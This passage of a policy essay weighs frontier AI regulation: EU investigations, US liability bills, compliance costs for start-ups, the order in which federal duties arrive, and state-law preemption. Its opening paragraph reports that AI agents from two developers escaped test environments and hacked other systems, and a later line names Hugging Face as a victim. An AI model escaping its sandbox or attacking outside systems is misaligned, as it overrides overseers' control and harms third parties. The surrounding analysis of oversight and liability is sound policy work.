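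The EU may soon use its new powers in response to the same kind of event. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission plans formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly starting this month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside the AI Act. If they are right, the 3% fine would not apply to some of the most dangerous things a developer does, and raising the cap would not change that.

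Several American proposals would make developers easier to sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes an October draft from a House Democrat that would help people harmed by AI claim damages. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This fits the 2026 incidents well, because a victim such as Hugging Face would not have to prove that anyone ordered the attack. The November framework addresses a narrower problem, which is that legal protections written for ordinary weapons could shield the military's AI suppliers from liability even for risks they should have foreseen. It would allow penalties against suppliers that knowingly conceal serious risks or recklessly ignore warnings.

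OpenAI's blueprint supports liability for severe harms but does not specify how careful a company must be. Khan notes that most liability law depends more on conduct, such as negligence, than on the size of the harm. A clause should therefore state whether following the rules protects a company in court or only counts as evidence that it was careful. The second option is better because a developer may know about a danger that the rules do not yet cover.

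### Compliance costs and large firms

The same duty costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than a large one. If audits, tests and legal work cost $20m a year, they take 0.03% of revenue at a company with $68bn in revenue, 4% at one with $500m and 40% at one with $50m. Khan compares the audit and evaluation requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it becomes able to compete at the frontier. Established companies may favour such rules partly for this reason, and OpenAI and Anthropic can afford them.

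How serious this is depends on whom the law covers. The duties Anthropic proposes would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn over $500m a year from AI or spend over $1bn on AI research and development. A newcomer covered because of its spending would pay at most 2% of its research budget in this example. That is a modest cost for checking a model that might help somebody attack a hospital, and it is unlikely to keep out a well-funded competitor.

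Delay is probably the more serious burden. A large developer can keep selling its existing models while a tester examines the new one, but a start-up may have only one model and a few months of cash. The government could test first-time entrants' models sooner, and fund the testing through a levy on revenue so that these companies pay little at first. It should not lower the safety standard for them, because a dangerous model does the same harm no matter who trained it.

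### Duties that arrive before the means to carry them out

Congress can impose a duty quickly, but training auditors and agreeing on methods takes years. Khan's main criticism of OpenAI's blueprint is that it presents a sequence of dependent steps as a list of separate ones. The audits need qualified auditors, the auditors need someone to certify them, and both need agreed ways to measure risks such as loss of control, which do not yet exist. If Congress overrides state law before these are in place, the state duties could end before the federal ones work.

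The SAFE AI Act shows how long such a period might be. The commerce secretary's emergency powers to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The bill leaves stronger state laws in place, so it would not create a gap. If another federal law copied that timetable and overrode SB 53 on the day it passed, then for a year and a half developers would have no general duty to publish safety frameworks.

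The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December. The early deadline may push companies to start, and a rough audit is better than none. But with so few qualified firms and no agreed standard for their work, developers can meet the deadline by choosing a friendly auditor or setting an easy question.

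Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that different state rules are costly and confusing, and that a federal framework will benefit consumers and industry only if it replaces them. The complaint is fair, but it would be stronger if the state laws contradicted one another. California, New York and Illinois define the most serious incidents in almost the same way, and a company can meet their different deadlines by following the shortest. Costs would rise if dozens of states each required their own tests or auditors.

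OpenAI proposes overriding state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Khan expects that phrase to cause years of litigation over where frontier safety ends and ordinary consumer protection begins. Anthropic would let federal law displace state powers only if the federal law is at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own proposal, and only over the specific functions that Congress takes on. ARI agrees, but its published conditions repeat several of Anthropic's sentences on this point almost word for word, so the agreement is less independent than it looks.

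Opinion in Congress has moved towards this narrower view. The Senate's September draft would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

A safer order for a federal law would be:

1. Protect whistleblowers and require public frameworks, test summaries and incident reports at once, using existing state laws as a template.
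2. Give the government tester its budget, hiring powers and secure computers.
3. Require government tests for the risks with the most advanced methods, starting with hacking.
4. Require private audits when there are enough qualified firms for the government to assign them at random.
5. Replace state duties one at a time, each only after the federal version is working.

An emergency power to halt a model, with a short time limit, should be in place from the start, because a dangerous model may appear before the rest of the system is ready. The new federal staff could also learn from working state laws while they build their own system.

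A workable clause on verification and enforcement must state:

- who checks each kind of claim, and which models, documents and staff they may see;
- who chooses and pays the checkers, and how long they must wait before working for a developer;
- what an auditor must publish, and who decides disputes over redactions;
- which communications with regulators and auditors are protected, and what an employer must prove after dismissing someone who made them;
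- which findings allow the government to delay, restrict or withdraw a model, for how long, and how the developer can appeal;
- what happens if the government misses its own deadline;
- how penalties grow with revenue, repetition and concealment, and how much a prompt report reduces them;
- whether compliance protects a developer from liability or only counts as evidence of care;
- which staff, methods and auditors must be in place before each duty starts and before any state law gives way.
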